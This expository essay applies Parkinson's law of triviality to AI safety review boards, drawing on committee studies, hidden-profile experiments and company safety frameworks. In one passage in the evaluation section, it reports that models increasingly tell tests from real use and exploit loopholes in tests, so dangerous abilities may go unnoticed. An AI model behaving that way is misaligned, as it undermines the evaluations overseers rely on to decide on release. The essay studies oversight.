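# Parkinson's Law of Triviality and the Agendas of AI Safety Review Boards

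## Parkinson's committee and the boards that review AI systems

According to the law of triviality, the time a committee spends on an agenda item will be "in inverse proportion to the sum involved". C. Northcote Parkinson, then a history professor at the University of Malaya in Singapore, proposed the law in "High Finance, or the Point of Vanishing Interest", a chapter of *Parkinson's Law* (1957), his short book of comic essays on administration. The chapter's best-known example is a bicycle shed, from which programmers later coined the word "bikeshedding" for long arguments over small matters.

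Committees now review advanced AI systems, and some can delay a release. Their agendas include matters that anyone at the table can discuss, such as the wording of a policy. They also include questions about what safety tests show, which few people can answer and experts disagree about. If Parkinson was right about committees in general, these committees may spend most of a meeting on the wording and approve the test results in minutes. Whether they do is an open question.

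### The reactor, the bicycle shed and the coffee

Parkinson starts with the people who sit on finance committees. He says that a millionaire understands a million pounds, and jokes that a half-starved economics lecturer does too, because the lecturer has never had a thousand or a million and both are equally real to him. Most committee members fall between the two. They are comfortable thinking in thousands but know nothing of millions. In his example, a committee of eleven such people, including the chairman, has reached Item Nine on its agenda.

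Item Nine is an atomic reactor, which Parkinson prices at £10 million in the British edition. The treasurer points the members to an appendix, a plan of the main building and a blueprint, and says the consulting engineer doubts the completion date. Four of the eleven members, including the chairman, do not know what a reactor is, and three more do not know what it is for. Of the remaining four, only two have any idea what one should cost. One of these, Mr Isaacson, says he would have preferred other contractors and consultants. The chairman answers that it is rather late to call in new advisers after spending so much on the present ones, and Isaacson asks for his remark to go in the minutes.

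That leaves Mr Brickworth, almost the only person in the room who knows the subject. He distrusts the round figure of £10 million. He wonders why the scheme requires demolishing an old building, why the estimate includes such a large sum for contingencies, and whether one of the experts is the man an oil company sued last year. He raises none of this. The others could not read the blueprint, and he would have to start by explaining what a reactor is to people who would never admit they needed to be told. "Better to say nothing", he decides, and he tells the chairman he has no comment. The committee approves the plans and lets the chairman sign the main contract, two and a half minutes after taking up the item.

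Some members now worry that they have contributed too little, and they want to show before the meeting ends that they are paying attention. Item Ten is a £350 bicycle shed for the clerical staff. Mr Softleigh thinks an aluminium roof is too expensive and suggests asbestos. Mr Holdfast wants galvanized iron and believes the builders could do it for £300. Mr Daring doubts that the staff need a shed at all. Everyone can picture a bicycle shed, so the debate runs for 45 minutes and may save £50. Item Eleven is refreshments for another committee's meetings, at 35 shillings a month, or £21 a year. Even the members who could not tell asbestos from iron know about coffee, so they argue for an hour and a quarter, then ask the secretary for more information and postpone the decision to the next meeting.

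Parkinson invented this story. He wrote the chapter as satire, in the voice of a social scientist reporting his findings, and in the preface to the American edition he assures readers that his theories come from "a vast and costly research establishment". Time magazine's reviewer recognized the joke and likened him to Stephen Potter, the English humorist who wrote mock manuals of one-upmanship. A reviewer quoted in the British edition thought that no department could really run as Parkinson describes, but that he had drawn every absurdity from things that do happen. That seems a fair reading. The story may be shrewd about committees, but neither its characters nor its figures are evidence. Parkinson changed the sums of money between the two editions but kept the discussion times the same.

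| Item | British edition | American edition | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic reactor | £10,000,000 | $10,000,000 | 2½ minutes | Approved |
| Bicycle shed | £350 | $2,350 | 45 minutes | Possible saving of £50 or $300 |
| Refreshments, per year | £21 | $57 | 75 minutes | Deferred |

### What AI boards have in front of them

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them before release and call these tests evaluations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines evaluations broadly, as systematic assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. In practice, an evaluation tests what a system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. To find out how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured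 how much the model helped novices in trials, tested whether it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology problems. A test of tendencies might look for signs that a model deceives its users. To test safeguards, testers write prompts designed to get past them.

Somebody has to decide what a test's score or observation means. If a model fails a dangerous task, it may be unable to do the task, or the testers may not have got the model to show all it can do. Bengio and colleagues report that interpreting tests has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A hard evaluation question is a question of this kind, which needs specialist knowledge and has no agreed answer.

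A company's safety framework is a written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a result reaches a set level. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023. In its 2025 survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to them. California's law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

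A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's survey contain such thresholds. One of OpenAI's covers any model that gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done using the tools of 2021. OpenAI has committed not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a similar threshold for systems that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. Anthropic also lists the protections it intends to maintain, including filters on the model's use and continual attempts to break them. Since February 2026, the company has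 kept these plans separate from the more ambitious measures it recommends to the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

An AI safety review board is a committee that reviews or advises on the training, use or release of an AI system, or decides whether to allow it. At OpenAI, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations on capability levels and safeguards, while the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board can delay or halt a release. Governments also intervene. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that in 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" while assessments of the model's capabilities continued.

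An item's stakes are how much better or worse things go depending on the board's decision, and they can be very high for release decisions. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

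Boards of this kind also review the wording of policies, so the same people can face both major and minor decisions, as Parkinson's committee did with the reactor and the bicycle shed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the company's framework as well as the evidence about its models. According to METR, the Frontier AI Governance Board at G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, both proposes updates to the framework and checks the most capable models against it. Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists five versions that took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The first was a complete rewrite, but some of the later changes were to terminology, style and clarity.

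### The argument in premises

The worry about AI boards is easier to test when its parts stand separately:

1. Committees talk longer about what their members grasp easily.
2. That talk displaces scrutiny of harder items.
3. On AI safety review boards, policy wording is easy and minor, while evaluation questions are hard and important.
4. AI safety review boards resemble such committees in the ways that matter.

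If all four claims are true, hard evaluation questions get too little attention from AI boards. People who accept this conclusion may also claim that agenda rules can correct the problem.

Parkinson worded his law in terms of money, but most items on an AI board's agenda have no price. His explanation, that people talk about the things they understand, still applies. This section uses "graspability" to mean the number of members who can form and defend an opinion on an item without special knowledge. In Parkinson's committee, coffee has a graspability of eleven and the reactor two at best.

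Long discussion of an easy item does harm only when it reduces the useful scrutiny that another item gets. A committee with time to spare can harmlessly debate a bicycle shed at length. Evidence that members enjoy discussing sheds does not by itself show that other items received less useful scrutiny as a result.

Anthropic's log gives some support to the premise about wording and evaluations, but it also shows that the two are harder to separate than the premise suggests. In February 2026 the company had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. That decision is comparable to the reactor on Parkinson's agenda. In April the company amended a sentence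 about AI doubling the rate of progress, because readers could take it to mean either that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive. It chose the first reading and described the edit as no significant change of substance. The edit looks like Parkinson's shed, because any careful reader could join the discussion. But the sentence defines a capability threshold, so an ambiguity in it could one day determine whether a model counts as having crossed it.

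No published study appears to have timed the discussions of an AI safety review board, so evidence on how meetings go has to come from other committees. It applies to AI boards only as far as they resemble those committees. The resemblance to Parkinson's committee is open to doubt. Most of the people Brickworth sat with did not know what a reactor was for, whereas the members of G42's board presumably all know what an AI model is. Two of the four lead the company's work on responsible AI, one is in charge of technology risk, and the fourth is its top lawyer. They may still differ a good deal in how well they can follow a dispute about a biology test, and if so, one of them could end up in Brickworth's position.

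A brief discussion can still be long enough. Parkinson's reactor came to the committee in a sub-committee's report, with a general design that a professor had approved, and two and a half minutes might be enough to ratify work that competent people had already done. The committee failed because Brickworth had good questions and did not ask them. Likewise, a short discussion by an AI board would matter if it left such questions unasked, and timing the discussion could not by itself establish that.

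The remedy considered here is an agenda rule, a standing rule on which items a committee takes, in what order, for how long and with what preparation. A board might take test results before policy edits, for example, or settle the edits in writing. Parkinson rejected the idea that order is what counts. In his chapter, a Dr Guggenheim belongs to a school which holds that the first seven items use up the time and the rest pass automatically. Guggenheim's lecture is met with derision, and Parkinson calls position on the agenda "a minor consideration". He offers no evidence for this, but researchers can check it against the records of real meetings.

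## What the law claims and what crowding out requires

Taken literally, the law of triviality is the equation t = c/s, where t is the time a committee spends on an item, s is the sum of money involved and c is a constant. An item that costs half as much takes twice as long. Parkinson gives sums and times for three items, and they do not fit the equation. The reactor costs £10 million and takes two and a half minutes, so c is 25 million. With that value, the £350 bicycle shed would take about 71,000 minutes, or nearly 50 days without a break, and the coffee, at £21 a year, would take more than two years. If c is calculated from the coffee instead, which takes 75 minutes, the reactor would take about a hundredth of a second.

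The times in Parkinson's story vary far less than the prices. The reactor costs about 28,600 times as much as the shed, but the shed takes only 18 times as long to discuss. The shed costs nearly 17 times as much as a year's coffee, but the coffee takes only two-thirds longer. Time therefore rises as price falls, but not in inverse proportion. A comic essay doesn't need exact figures, but the claim worth testing is only that cheaper items tend to take longer. Measuring how much longer requires records of real meetings.

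Even the rank order holds over only part of the range. At the end of the chapter, Parkinson says he does not know whether an item of £10 or £5 would take longer still than the coffee. He tentatively suggests that the tendency reverses at some point, because members decide that the sum is beneath their notice. This is the "point of vanishing interest" in the chapter's title. If it lay at £15, he suggests, a treasurer could avoid an argument over a £26 item by presenting it as two items, one of £14 and one of £12. He guesses that the point is whatever a member would be willing to lose on a bet or give to charity. He thinks items of £10 and £10 million may well take the same time, between two and four and a half minutes.

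With these pages included, the law is that discussion time first rises with the sum of money at stake, then falls as the sums become large. This makes the law hard to refute. If a researcher found that £50 items took longer than £5 items, Parkinson could say that the £5 items lay below the vanishing point. A fair test would have to fix that point in advance.

### Stakes or graspability

Parkinson's story fits two claims, because the reactor is both the most expensive item on the agenda and the one that the fewest members understand. Committees might hurry an item because a great deal depends on it (the stakes reading) or because few members can form an opinion on it (the graspability reading). Parkinson's wording supports the stakes reading, if money is taken as a rough measure of stakes, but his explanations mostly support the graspability reading because they depend on what the members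 can picture.

The stakes reading and the graspability reading make different predictions about an item that is expensive but familiar. Suppose the committee has to decide whether to move the entire staff to a building across town, at a cost of £10 million. Every member travels to work and has views on parking. The stakes reading predicts that the move will go through in minutes, while the graspability reading predicts the longest debate of the year. For a cheap but obscure item, such as a £300 change to the file format of the engineering archive, the stakes reading predicts a long debate and the graspability reading a short one.

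| Item | Sum | Familiar? | Stakes reading | Graspability reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Large | No | Short discussion | Short discussion |
| Office move | Large | Yes | Short discussion | Long discussion |
| File format | Small | No | Long discussion | Short discussion |
| Bicycle shed | Small | Yes | Long discussion | Long discussion |

Parkinson's committee never considers an item like those in the two middle rows, so the story can't be used to decide between the readings. An AI safety review board might well face one, such as whether to postpone a release by three months, where the stakes are high and every member can have an opinion. If boards decide such questions quickly, that favours the stakes reading. If they discuss them at length but accept the underlying test results without comment, that favours the graspability reading, which is the only one the worry about AI boards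 requires.

Parkinson's committee members are at home with thousands but not with millions, and he says of the shed that £350 is "well within everybody's comprehension". A sum can therefore be hard to grasp even when the thing it buys is not. The committee might spend an hour on parking at the new offices and never ask whether £10 million is a reasonable price. Timing the whole item would record a long discussion without showing that almost none of it was about the part that mattered most.

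### Two ideas often confused with the law

Parkinson is better known for a different law, that "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion" (Parkinson, 1955). His example is an elderly lady who takes a whole day to send a postcard, a job that he says in the book would take a busy man three minutes. This law is about how long a task takes when there is time to spare, whereas the law of triviality is about how a committee divides its time among items. Both can be true of the same meeting, which makes the length of a debate hard to interpret. A 45-minute debate about a shed may show a preference for easy subjects, but it may also show that the committee had time to spare.

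The other idea, a paradox named after the physicist Edward Fredkin, is that people find it hardest to choose between options that seem almost equally good, which is when the choice matters least. Fredkin's paradox concerns the difference between the options, while Parkinson's law concerns the item itself. If a committee had to choose between two nearly identical reactors, the paradox would predict a long deliberation and the law a short one. The stakes of that choice would be low, despite the £10 million, because things would go about equally well either way. For the shed, both ideas predict a long discussion, since asbestos and galvanized iron are easy to discuss and not very different as roofs. The story therefore cannot show which of these features keeps the members talking.

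Spending a long time on a close choice can be sensible. *The allocation of time in decision-making* (Chabris, Laibson and colleagues, 2009) models a person who has only rough estimates of what two options are worth and can improve them by thinking. This person should stop early when one option is clearly ahead and keep thinking when the two are close. When people made 27 choices involving payoffs at different times, with real incentives, the model accounted for 54% of the variance in average decision time. These were individuals choosing for themselves, with no other agenda items waiting, but the result suggests some caution about calling every long debate over a small difference a waste.

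Programmers who complain of bikeshedding usually have the graspability reading in mind. Kamp (1999) emailed *A bike shed (any colour will do) on greener grass* to other developers of the FreeBSD operating system after a long quarrel over whether a pause command should accept fractions of a second. In it, he explained that people who cannot grasp the reactor assume somebody else has checked it.

### Jordan's test on a local authority

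In *A Note on Committee Behaviour Patterns*, Jordan (1979), at the University of Rhodesia, tested both of Parkinson's laws on a real committee. Jordan used the minutes of 22 meetings of one standing committee of a local authority, from August 1977 to July 1978. The meetings lasted 2,445 minutes in total and covered 315 agenda items, at a little under eight minutes per item.

On the law of triviality, Jordan reported "no correlation" between how trivial an item was and how long the committee discussed it. The note gives four examples, in Zimbabwe Rhodesian dollars. Items of ZR$3,000 and ZR$7.8 million each took about 25 minutes, while an item of ZR$93,000 took two minutes and one of ZR$74,000 took 35. If discussion time were exactly inversely proportional to cost, the ZR$3,000 item would have taken 2,600 times as long as the ZR$7.8 million one, and the two middle items, which cost nearly the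 same, would have taken nearly the same time.

Jordan thought the more probable cause was the members' level of understanding, with well-understood subjects producing more discussion. This rejects the stakes reading in favour of the graspability reading. But Jordan did not measure understanding, so the support for graspability is conjecture. The rejection of the stakes reading is not very secure either, because the note gives neither a correlation coefficient nor the number of the 315 items that had a price. Four examples are enough to refute a law without exceptions, but not to rule out a moderate tendency.

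The evidence is better on the other law. The fewer items the committee had on its agenda, the longer it spent on each.

| Items on the agenda | Minutes per item | Number of meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 25.9 | 7 |
| 6–10 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 11–15 | 8.7 | 4 |
| 16–20 | 8.6 | 3 |
| 21–25 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 26–30 | 5.8 | 2 |
| More than 30 | 4.5 | 1 |

Jordan attributes this to members unconsciously talking longer when they know the agenda is short, and to the chairman loosening control. Members also found more to talk about, since at regular meetings they had the minutes of at least three other committees in front of them and could raise matters from those. Two-thirds of the additional items came up at meetings with shorter than average agendas. A second standing committee, which had no such opportunity, showed the same pattern more weakly, averaging four minutes per item on a typical agenda of 46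 items, three minutes when there were 55 and five when there were 30.

Part of the gap in the table probably has a simpler cause. Jordan's list of dates shows that all seven meetings with five items or fewer were extra meetings outside the committee's regular monthly series. A committee that calls an extra meeting for three matters has presumably picked ones that need the time. Among the twelve regular meetings, the effect is smaller but still there. The four with the shortest agendas (12 to 18 items) averaged about nine minutes per item. The four with the longest (25 to 34 items) averaged five and a half, or nearly seven without the 23 items that the committee carried over from two of them.

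This also weakens the comparison of the four priced items. The committee spent an average of 47 minutes on each item at one of the extra meetings and two and a half minutes at another, so how long an item took depended a good deal on what else was on the agenda. Jordan does not say whether the four priced items came from similar meetings. A better test would compare cheap and expensive items from the same meeting.

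### When long talk does harm

Jordan's committee held ten meetings besides its twelve regular ones and could carry items over when it ran out of time, so a long debate on one item did not necessarily take time away from another. Jordan also says that a crowded agenda can lead to incisive debate and a light one to deeper consideration.

Parkinson's own story is a poor example of crowding out. The reactor comes before the shed on the agenda, and the committee has already approved the reactor contract when Mr Softleigh objects to the shed's aluminium roof. Unless the chairman hurried the reactor item to leave room for later ones, the 45 minutes spent on the shed took no time from the reactor. The reactor item did affect the shed discussion, since the members talk about the shed partly because they had so little to say about the reactor. If the two hours spent on the shed and the coffee crowded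 anything out, it was Item Twelve, the next item on the agenda.

For one item to crowd out scrutiny of another, meeting time has to be limited, the hard item has to gain from more of it, and nobody can have examined that item properly elsewhere. An invented example shows how much depends on these conditions. A board has 60 minutes for two items, the wording of a policy and a hard evaluation question. The value of discussing an item for t minutes is

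V(1 − e^(−t/k)).

Here V is the most that discussing an item could be worth, and k determines how quickly the board approaches that value. After k minutes the board has obtained about 63% of V, and after 2k minutes about 86%, so each further minute adds less than the one before. For the wording, V is 1 and k is 10. The evaluation question matters ten times as much and takes longer to discuss, so V is 10 and k is 40.

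Suppose the board behaves like Parkinson's committee and spends 50 minutes on the wording and 10 on the evaluation. It gets 0.99 from the wording, which is nearly the maximum, and 2.21 from the evaluation, for a total of about 3.2. The best division, about 5 minutes on the wording and 55 on the evaluation, would give about 7.9, so the board loses more than half of the hour's possible value. At the 50/10 split, another minute on the evaluation would be worth nearly 300 times as much as another minute on the wording.

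Now suppose that none of the members knows enough to question the test results, so they cannot make use of the time. Setting k for the evaluation at 1,000 and leaving its V at 10 represents this case. The question is as important as before, but an hour of discussion does little to resolve it. The 50/10 split is now worth about 1.1 and the best split about 1.3. The board still spends most of its meeting on wording, but it loses almost nothing by doing so.

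Competent work done elsewhere has a similar effect. Suppose k is again 40, specialists have already scrutinized the evaluation for two hours, as productively per minute as the board would, and the board has the full benefit of their work. Only about 0.5 of the original 10 is left to gain. The board adds about 1.1 with the 50/10 split and could have added about 1.2.

| Situation | 50 minutes on wording, 10 on evaluation | Best split | Loss |
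|---|---|---|---|
| Members can use the time (k = 40) | 3.2 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Members cannot use it (k = 1,000) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Specialists have already spent two hours on it | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

If the meeting can run on, the loss in the first row disappears too. The board could spend 50 minutes on the wording and then 55 on the evaluation. The long discussion of wording would take up part of the members' afternoon without reducing the time spent on the evaluation.

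The middle row poses a problem for the usual complaint about bikeshedding. On the graspability reading, a committee hurries the items its members understand least, but those may also be the items on which more talk would do least good. Most of Parkinson's committee could not have improved the contract just by spending another 40 minutes on the reactor. The time would have been valuable only if Brickworth had used it to ask his questions. The dangerous case is therefore an item obscure enough for most members to avoid, on a committee where somebody knows enough to use the time. If nobody does, the board needs different people or outside advice rather than a longer slot on the agenda.

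The formula also favors the hard item by assuming that scrutiny adds value from the first minute. Brickworth would have had to begin by explaining what a reactor is. When an item needs such explanation, a small correction to the agenda could fail where a large one would succeed. If the first 20 minutes on the evaluation go to explanation, moving 10 minutes to it from the wording achieves nothing, while moving 40 adds about 5 to the value of the meeting.

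### Decisions made while attention is elsewhere

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, explain how a committee with no attention left for a hard item may decide it anyway instead of putting it off. They were interested in organizations, especially universities, where goals are unclear, members do not really understand how the place works, and people drift in and out of decisions. They suggest that in such an organization an occasion for a decision is like a garbage can. People throw in whatever problems and solutions they have, and what ends up in one can depends on which other cans are available at the time.

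"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" distinguishes three ways of reaching a decision. In a decision by resolution, people work on the problems attached to a choice until they solve them. In a decision by oversight, the problems are attached to other choices at that moment, and somebody has the energy to settle this one quickly. In a decision by flight, problems hold up a choice until they move to a more attractive one, and the original choice then goes through with nothing solved. Parkinson's reactor is close to a decision by oversight. Brickworth knows of real problems with the scheme but doesn't raise them, so approval takes almost no effort.

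Cohen and colleagues simulated this account on a computer in 324 situations, each with ten choices, twenty problems and ten decision makers. On average, the simulated organizations made nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Important choices were less likely to resolve problems than unimportant ones. Among choices that arrived early, the organizations made 86% of the important ones by oversight or flight, against 54% of the unimportant ones. Among late arrivals, the figures were 65% and 60%. When problems demanded more energy, the share of choices made by oversight or flight rose from 45% under a light load to 70% under a moderate one, then fell to 64% under a heavy one.

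These percentages come from a computer simulation and depend on its assumptions. "Important" refers to a choice's place in a hierarchy, which restricts the problems or people that can reach it, and not to the choice's stakes. The simulated decision makers also put their energy into whichever available choice is closest to completion. The researchers built in that preference, so the simulation is not evidence that real committees have it.

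Critics have also pointed out that the 1972 code matched the verbal theory only loosely. *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Fioretti and Lomi, 2008) rebuilt the simulation to follow the theory more closely. It concluded that a few of the original results were artefacts of the old program, but that the model's basic insights held over a wide range of settings.

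For a review board, the useful part is the idea of oversight. A board focused on a policy edit may approve a release quickly rather than delay it, because its members never developed the doubts about the release that would have slowed them down.

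## Why groups dwell on what everyone can discuss

Imagine a board of five with two items on its agenda, a draft policy and the test results for a new model. All five members have read the draft, but only one, an evaluation specialist, has studied the results and could discuss them usefully. Research on groups and decisions offers three mechanisms that could still lead the board to debate the draft's wording at length, even if every member is diligent and cares about safety.

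### Facts that only one member knows

Shared-information bias is the tendency of groups to discuss what all members already know more than what only one member knows. Chance alone can produce it. Suppose a board has five members, and each mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A fact that only the specialist knows comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all five know goes unmentioned only if all five omit it, which happens about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so it comes up about 83% of the time. If the draft contains ten facts that everyone knows and the results contain ten that only the specialist knows, the board will hear on average about eight from the draft and three from the results.

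When n members know a fact and each mentions it with probability p, the chance that it comes up is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A larger board widens the gap. With ten members, a fact that everyone knows comes up 97% of the time, while the specialist's fact stays at 30%. The gap shrinks if members mention nine-tenths of what they know, because the specialist's facts then come up 90% of the time and the common ones almost always. For a board of five, the gap is widest when members mention about a third of what they know, so the example is near the maximum.

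Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether real groups lose facts in this way. They asked 228 students to act as political caucuses and choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile had 16 items, which a separate sample had rated beforehand. Candidate A had the best profile, with eight positive items, four neutral and four negative. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative.

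The students read about the candidates alone, recorded a preference and then met in groups of four. In some groups everyone read the complete profiles. In the others, the researchers gave each member partial profiles chosen to mislead. Each member saw two of A's eight positive items but all four of his negative ones. Together the four held every item, so they could have rebuilt the full profiles by talking. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, an arrangement in which the group's combined facts favour one option but each member's share favours another.

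The hidden profile had two versions. In one, the material each member read favoured B. In the other, two members read material favouring B and two read material favouring C, because the researchers thought disagreement might make the groups exchange more information. They warned everyone that other members might know things they did not.

| What members read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
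|---|---|---|---|
| Complete profiles | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Hidden profile, all readings favour B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Hidden profile, readings split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Across the two hidden-profile versions, 18% of groups chose the best candidate, A. Discussion did not correct the members' partial view. Where every member's reading favoured B, his support rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Disagreement among members did not help either. All seven hidden-profile groups that chose A happened to include at least two members who preferred him from the start. Seven groups is a small sample, but this result is discouraging for a lone specialist.

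Stasser and Titus asked participants to list what they remembered about the candidates before and after meeting. After the meeting, members of the hidden-profile groups remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand, but not significantly more of his bad ones. This is consistent with groups discussing many facts that everyone already knew, but the study did not measure the discussion itself. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, examined what three-person groups discussed while working out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared than unshared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

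The evidence that groups miss hidden profiles has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies in a meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when all members had all the information. The same paper notes that larger groups have typically talked for longer and spent a greater proportion of the discussion on shared information, but did not necessarily bring up more of what only one member knew or make better decisions.

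The result may reflect disagreement among the students about what makes a good president, since a third of those who read the complete profiles preferred someone other than candidate A. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes dealt with this by giving each characteristic a rating and paying participants for choosing the best candidate. The groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

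Researchers disagree more about the cause. In one experiment in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, people received partial information about job candidates and then read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. They still hardly ever solved the hidden profile, even though no group had withheld anything from them or rushed them to agree. The paper's explanation is that people evaluate new facts in a way that suits the preference they already have. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* points to repetition instead. Shared arguments come up repeatedly, and listeners fail to discount the ones they have already heard.

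The preference for discussing shared facts is also weaker than researchers once expected, and groups show less of it when they have only a few options to choose from or less than half an hour to talk. So the greater chance that a shared fact gets mentioned explains only part of what goes wrong in these groups, and perhaps not the largest part. Still, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better, whatever the type of task.

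Shared-information bias would lead the board of five to raise and repeat points from the draft, while many of the specialist's facts about the results would never come up. Facts that count against what the others already think are the most likely to be left out or discounted. If four members lean towards releasing the model, the one person who knows of a worrying detail in the test results may not mention it, and if it does come up, the other four may interpret it to fit their preference.

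This finding may not apply to agendas, for two reasons. First, each group in the experiments made a single decision, so the results show which facts get discussed, not how a committee divides its time between items. The experiments did not test whether an item on which members raise fewer facts also gets a shorter discussion, though that is a natural inference. Second, the students could not tell who held which facts, whereas a board knows which member studied the results and can ask them. However, *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* raises the possibility that groups overlook fewer unshared facts when they believe the task has a demonstrably correct answer. Hard evaluation questions have no agreed answer, so a board working on one may not get this benefit.

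A meeting transcript could provide evidence against shared-information bias. Researchers would list the relevant facts in both documents before the meeting, then check which ones members mentioned. If members mentioned the specialist's facts as often as those from the draft, the bias would not explain a short discussion of the results. If they mentioned every fact and the board still misjudged the model, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt would have the better explanation.

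### Knowing when to stop

Members also have to judge how much thought an item deserves, and people are not very good at this even when they work alone. Descamps, Massoni and Page (2021) studied the problem in *Learning to hesitate* with a guessing game. A computer randomly picked one of two urns, one with six white balls and four black, the other with four white and six black. The player could pay to see balls drawn from the chosen urn, one every two seconds, with each ball replaced before the next draw. After stopping, the player guessed which urn it was and earned 20 Australian dollars if correct and nothing if wrong.

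Descamps and colleagues had 162 students play 80 rounds each and paid them for one round picked at random. Each draw of a ball cost some players 10 cents, others 50 cents and others a dollar. The best strategy is to keep drawing until the next draw would cost more than it is worth. At a dollar a ball, the first draw raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 60%, which is worth $2 on a $20 prize, and the player should then stop. At 10 cents, the player should keep drawing until one colour leads by five, which takes 19 draws on average.

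| Price of a ball | Average draws under the best strategy | Average draws by players |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 19.1 | 9.4 |
| $0.50 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| $1.00 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

Players drew too few balls when they should have drawn many and too many when they should have drawn few. This cost them 10% to 25% of what they could have earned. With practice they came closer to the best strategy when balls were expensive, but not when balls were cheap.

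The published paper shows that random errors in judgement can produce the pattern. A player who should stop after one ball can hardly stop too early, so most errors add draws, while a player who should draw 19 has many chances to stop too soon. Even if the chance of wrongly stopping after each ball were only 5%, that player would get past the first 18 only about 40% of the time. Likewise, someone reading a long evaluation report may decide at any page that they have seen enough.

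The experiment kept the prize at $20 and changed only the price of information, so it did not compare important decisions with trivial ones and does not prove the law of triviality. To make the stakes feel larger, the researchers presented the $20 to some players as money they already had and would lose by guessing wrong. Those players did not draw significantly more balls. Overall, players drew more than twice as many balls at 10 cents as at a dollar, so the problem that deserved more attention got more, though not nearly enough. Errors of this kind would not by themselves lead Parkinson's committee to give the most time to the item that deserves the least.

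Other experiments more closely resemble the choice between aluminium and galvanized iron. In *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014) found that people consistently spend too much of their time on choices where they are close to indifferent, as in Fredkin's paradox. People did better when the experimenters put a time limit on their choices. A limit could not have helped if people had already been dividing their time well, so the result counts against Chabris and colleagues' view that long thought about such choices is a sensible use of time.

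Sela and Berger (2012) argue in *Decision Quicksand* that people also get stuck because they take the feeling of difficulty as a sign of importance. When a choice they expected to be easy turns out to be hard, it starts to seem important, and they spend still more effort on it. The effect should be weaker for decisions they expected to be hard. A board might open the draft expecting to approve a sentence, discover that two members read it differently, and conclude from the argument that the sentence matters a great deal. Sometimes it does, as with Anthropic's ambiguous sentence about the rate of AI progress, but the difficulty would feel the same if it did not.

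All these experiments tested individuals, not committees. Committees might cancel out some of the errors, because a member who wants to stop too early may be balanced by one who wants to go on. They might also make things worse, since one member who keeps debating a sentence can prolong the meeting for everyone. Even for individuals, the evidence is thin on the kind of thinking that boards do. Dzionara and Witzig (2024), in *Behavioral Time Choices in Speed-Accuracy Trade-offs*, note that cognitive scientists have studied the speed-accuracy trade-off extensively in movement and perception, but that there is little evidence on more deliberate economic decisions.

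If the findings do carry over, the specialist may stop examining the results too soon, and the whole board may argue too long over two phrasings that would work about equally well. A board could test both predictions by changing how long it spends on each item. It could give the specialist another day with the results. If nothing in them changes the specialist's view, there is little sign of stopping too early. For the draft, it could cut the discussion short at some meetings and have people who were not there compare the texts. If the shorter discussions produced noticeably worse policies, the extra discussion was useful.

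### Questions that members do not ask

Committee members may also speak when they can look competent and stay silent when a question would expose their ignorance. That would explain why nobody on Parkinson's committee asks what a reactor is. It also helps explain Brickworth's silence, since his questions would have revealed how little the others knew.

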